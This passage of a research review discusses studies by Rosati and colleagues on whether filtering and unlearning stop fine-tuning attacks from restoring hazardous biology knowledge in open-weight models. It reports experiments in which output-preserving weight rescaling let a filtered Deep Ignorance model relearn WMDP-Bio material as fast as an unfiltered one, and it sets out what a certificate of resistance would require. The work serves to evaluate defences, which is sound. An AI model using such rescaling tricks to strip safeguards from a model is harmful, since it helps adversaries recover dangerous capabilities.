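Rosati and colleagues also tested this with a small language model connected to a news classifier, whose internal representation initially contained no information about an article's topic. They scaled one part of the classifier by different amounts, which left its output unchanged. At full scale, it typically passed 70% accuracy after a single training step. At a fiftieth of that scale, it took about 300 steps, and at slightly smaller scales it didn't reach that accuracy within 500. An adversary could restore the original speed at a fiftieth of the scale by multiplying the learning rate by 2,500, so the slowdown isn't evidence of strong resistance.

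In another test, they trained a small BERT model to stop distinguishing world news from business news. In one run, it needed 280 steps to relearn the difference. After a change to the weights that left all its outputs the same, it needed only 25. A pretrained copy that they had never trained to classify news needed about 75 steps, and a model with random weights needed more than 1,000. General pretraining alone therefore made the task much easier to learn.

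These results follow the general rule that rearranging a model's weights without changing its outputs keeps the information the same but may change the speed of learning. A certificate based on information therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning arrangement the adversary can reach.

### A second look at Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues made the strongest experimental case for filtering by showing that filtered models learned hazardous biology more slowly than unfiltered ones. Rosati and colleagues asked whether the filtered models were slower because they lacked information or because of how their weights happened to be arranged. They took one filtered and one unfiltered model from that study and applied a change that took little compute and left each model's outputs intact. They then trained the models on WMDP-Bio questions, holding out 100 for testing. The table shows averages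 over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

After the change, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the held-out questions, which better test whether it had learned the subject, it was still six points behind. The change had closed about 60% of the original 14.7-point gap.

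It is hard to tell whether the remaining six-point gap is real. The test has only 100 questions, so each model's score has a sampling error of about five points. The three runs don't reduce this error much, because they used the same held-out questions and differed only in the order of the training examples.

The last row is the better evidence against a simple reading of the original study. The unfiltered model had learned from the hazardous papers, yet a change to its weights made it slower to train than the filtered model. Slow learning in a test like this therefore does not, by itself, show that a model lacks knowledge.

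However, the comparison is incomplete. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but didn't report the same change for the unfiltered one. If the unfiltered model had sped up too, filtering might have kept its advantage. Their theory requires comparing each model in its fastest reachable form, but they tested only two forms of each.

The attack also used only 293 updates on multiple-choice questions, whereas the original attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 updates on scientific papers. Training on the questions may also have taught the models to exploit the clues in this test's answer options.

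Finally, all the runs used plain gradient descent. Many people fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight and may react differently to the same change. In the February tests, which used a version of Adam, a filtered Deep Ignorance model took about 126 steps to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio at the highest learning rate, compared with 20 to 66 for models protected by other methods. The other models had a different origin, though, so filtering may not explain all of the difference. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model barely learns at low rates, so some of the apparent resistance at those rates did not come from the filter.

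In the introduction to the October paper, Rosati and colleagues call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". They later limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and add that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. The reanalysis supports the later wording, because it shows that the measured advantage depends partly on how the weights are arranged, but doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

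### What a valid certificate would need

Relearning would provably take many updates if the weights had to move far and each update could move them only a short distance. Suppose every set of weights with the dangerous ability is at least a distance R from the released weights, and no update can move the weights by more than s. The adversary then needs at least R/s updates. If R is 50 and s is 0.05, that is 1,000 updates.

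The calculation is easy, but a developer would have trouble justifying the numbers. To establish R, they would have to show that no set of weights within that distance has the ability, which nobody knows how to check for a model with billions of weights. To establish s, they would have to limit the learning rate and the size of the gradients throughout the attack. They would also have to account for changes made before training, because rescaling the weights can change both numbers without affecting the model's outputs.

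Rosati and colleagues set out similar requirements. A certificate has to limit the adversary's progress along every path the attack could take, even as the model's internal features change during training, so measuring the model once before release isn't enough. In the same paper, they prove a bound in the opposite direction, a number of steps that is enough for an attack to succeed under certain conditions. This bound can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong.

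The assumptions are most realistic when a company fine-tunes a hosted model on a customer's behalf. The company chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can stop the customer from rearranging the weights. A certificate covering only the attacks possible under those restrictions would be useful, although the company would still need a way to establish R or something like it.

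Once the weights are public, nobody can enforce such limits. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets people run approved computations on encrypted data without seeing the data. Both would restrict what people can do with the weights instead of slowing training, so a model protected this way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.
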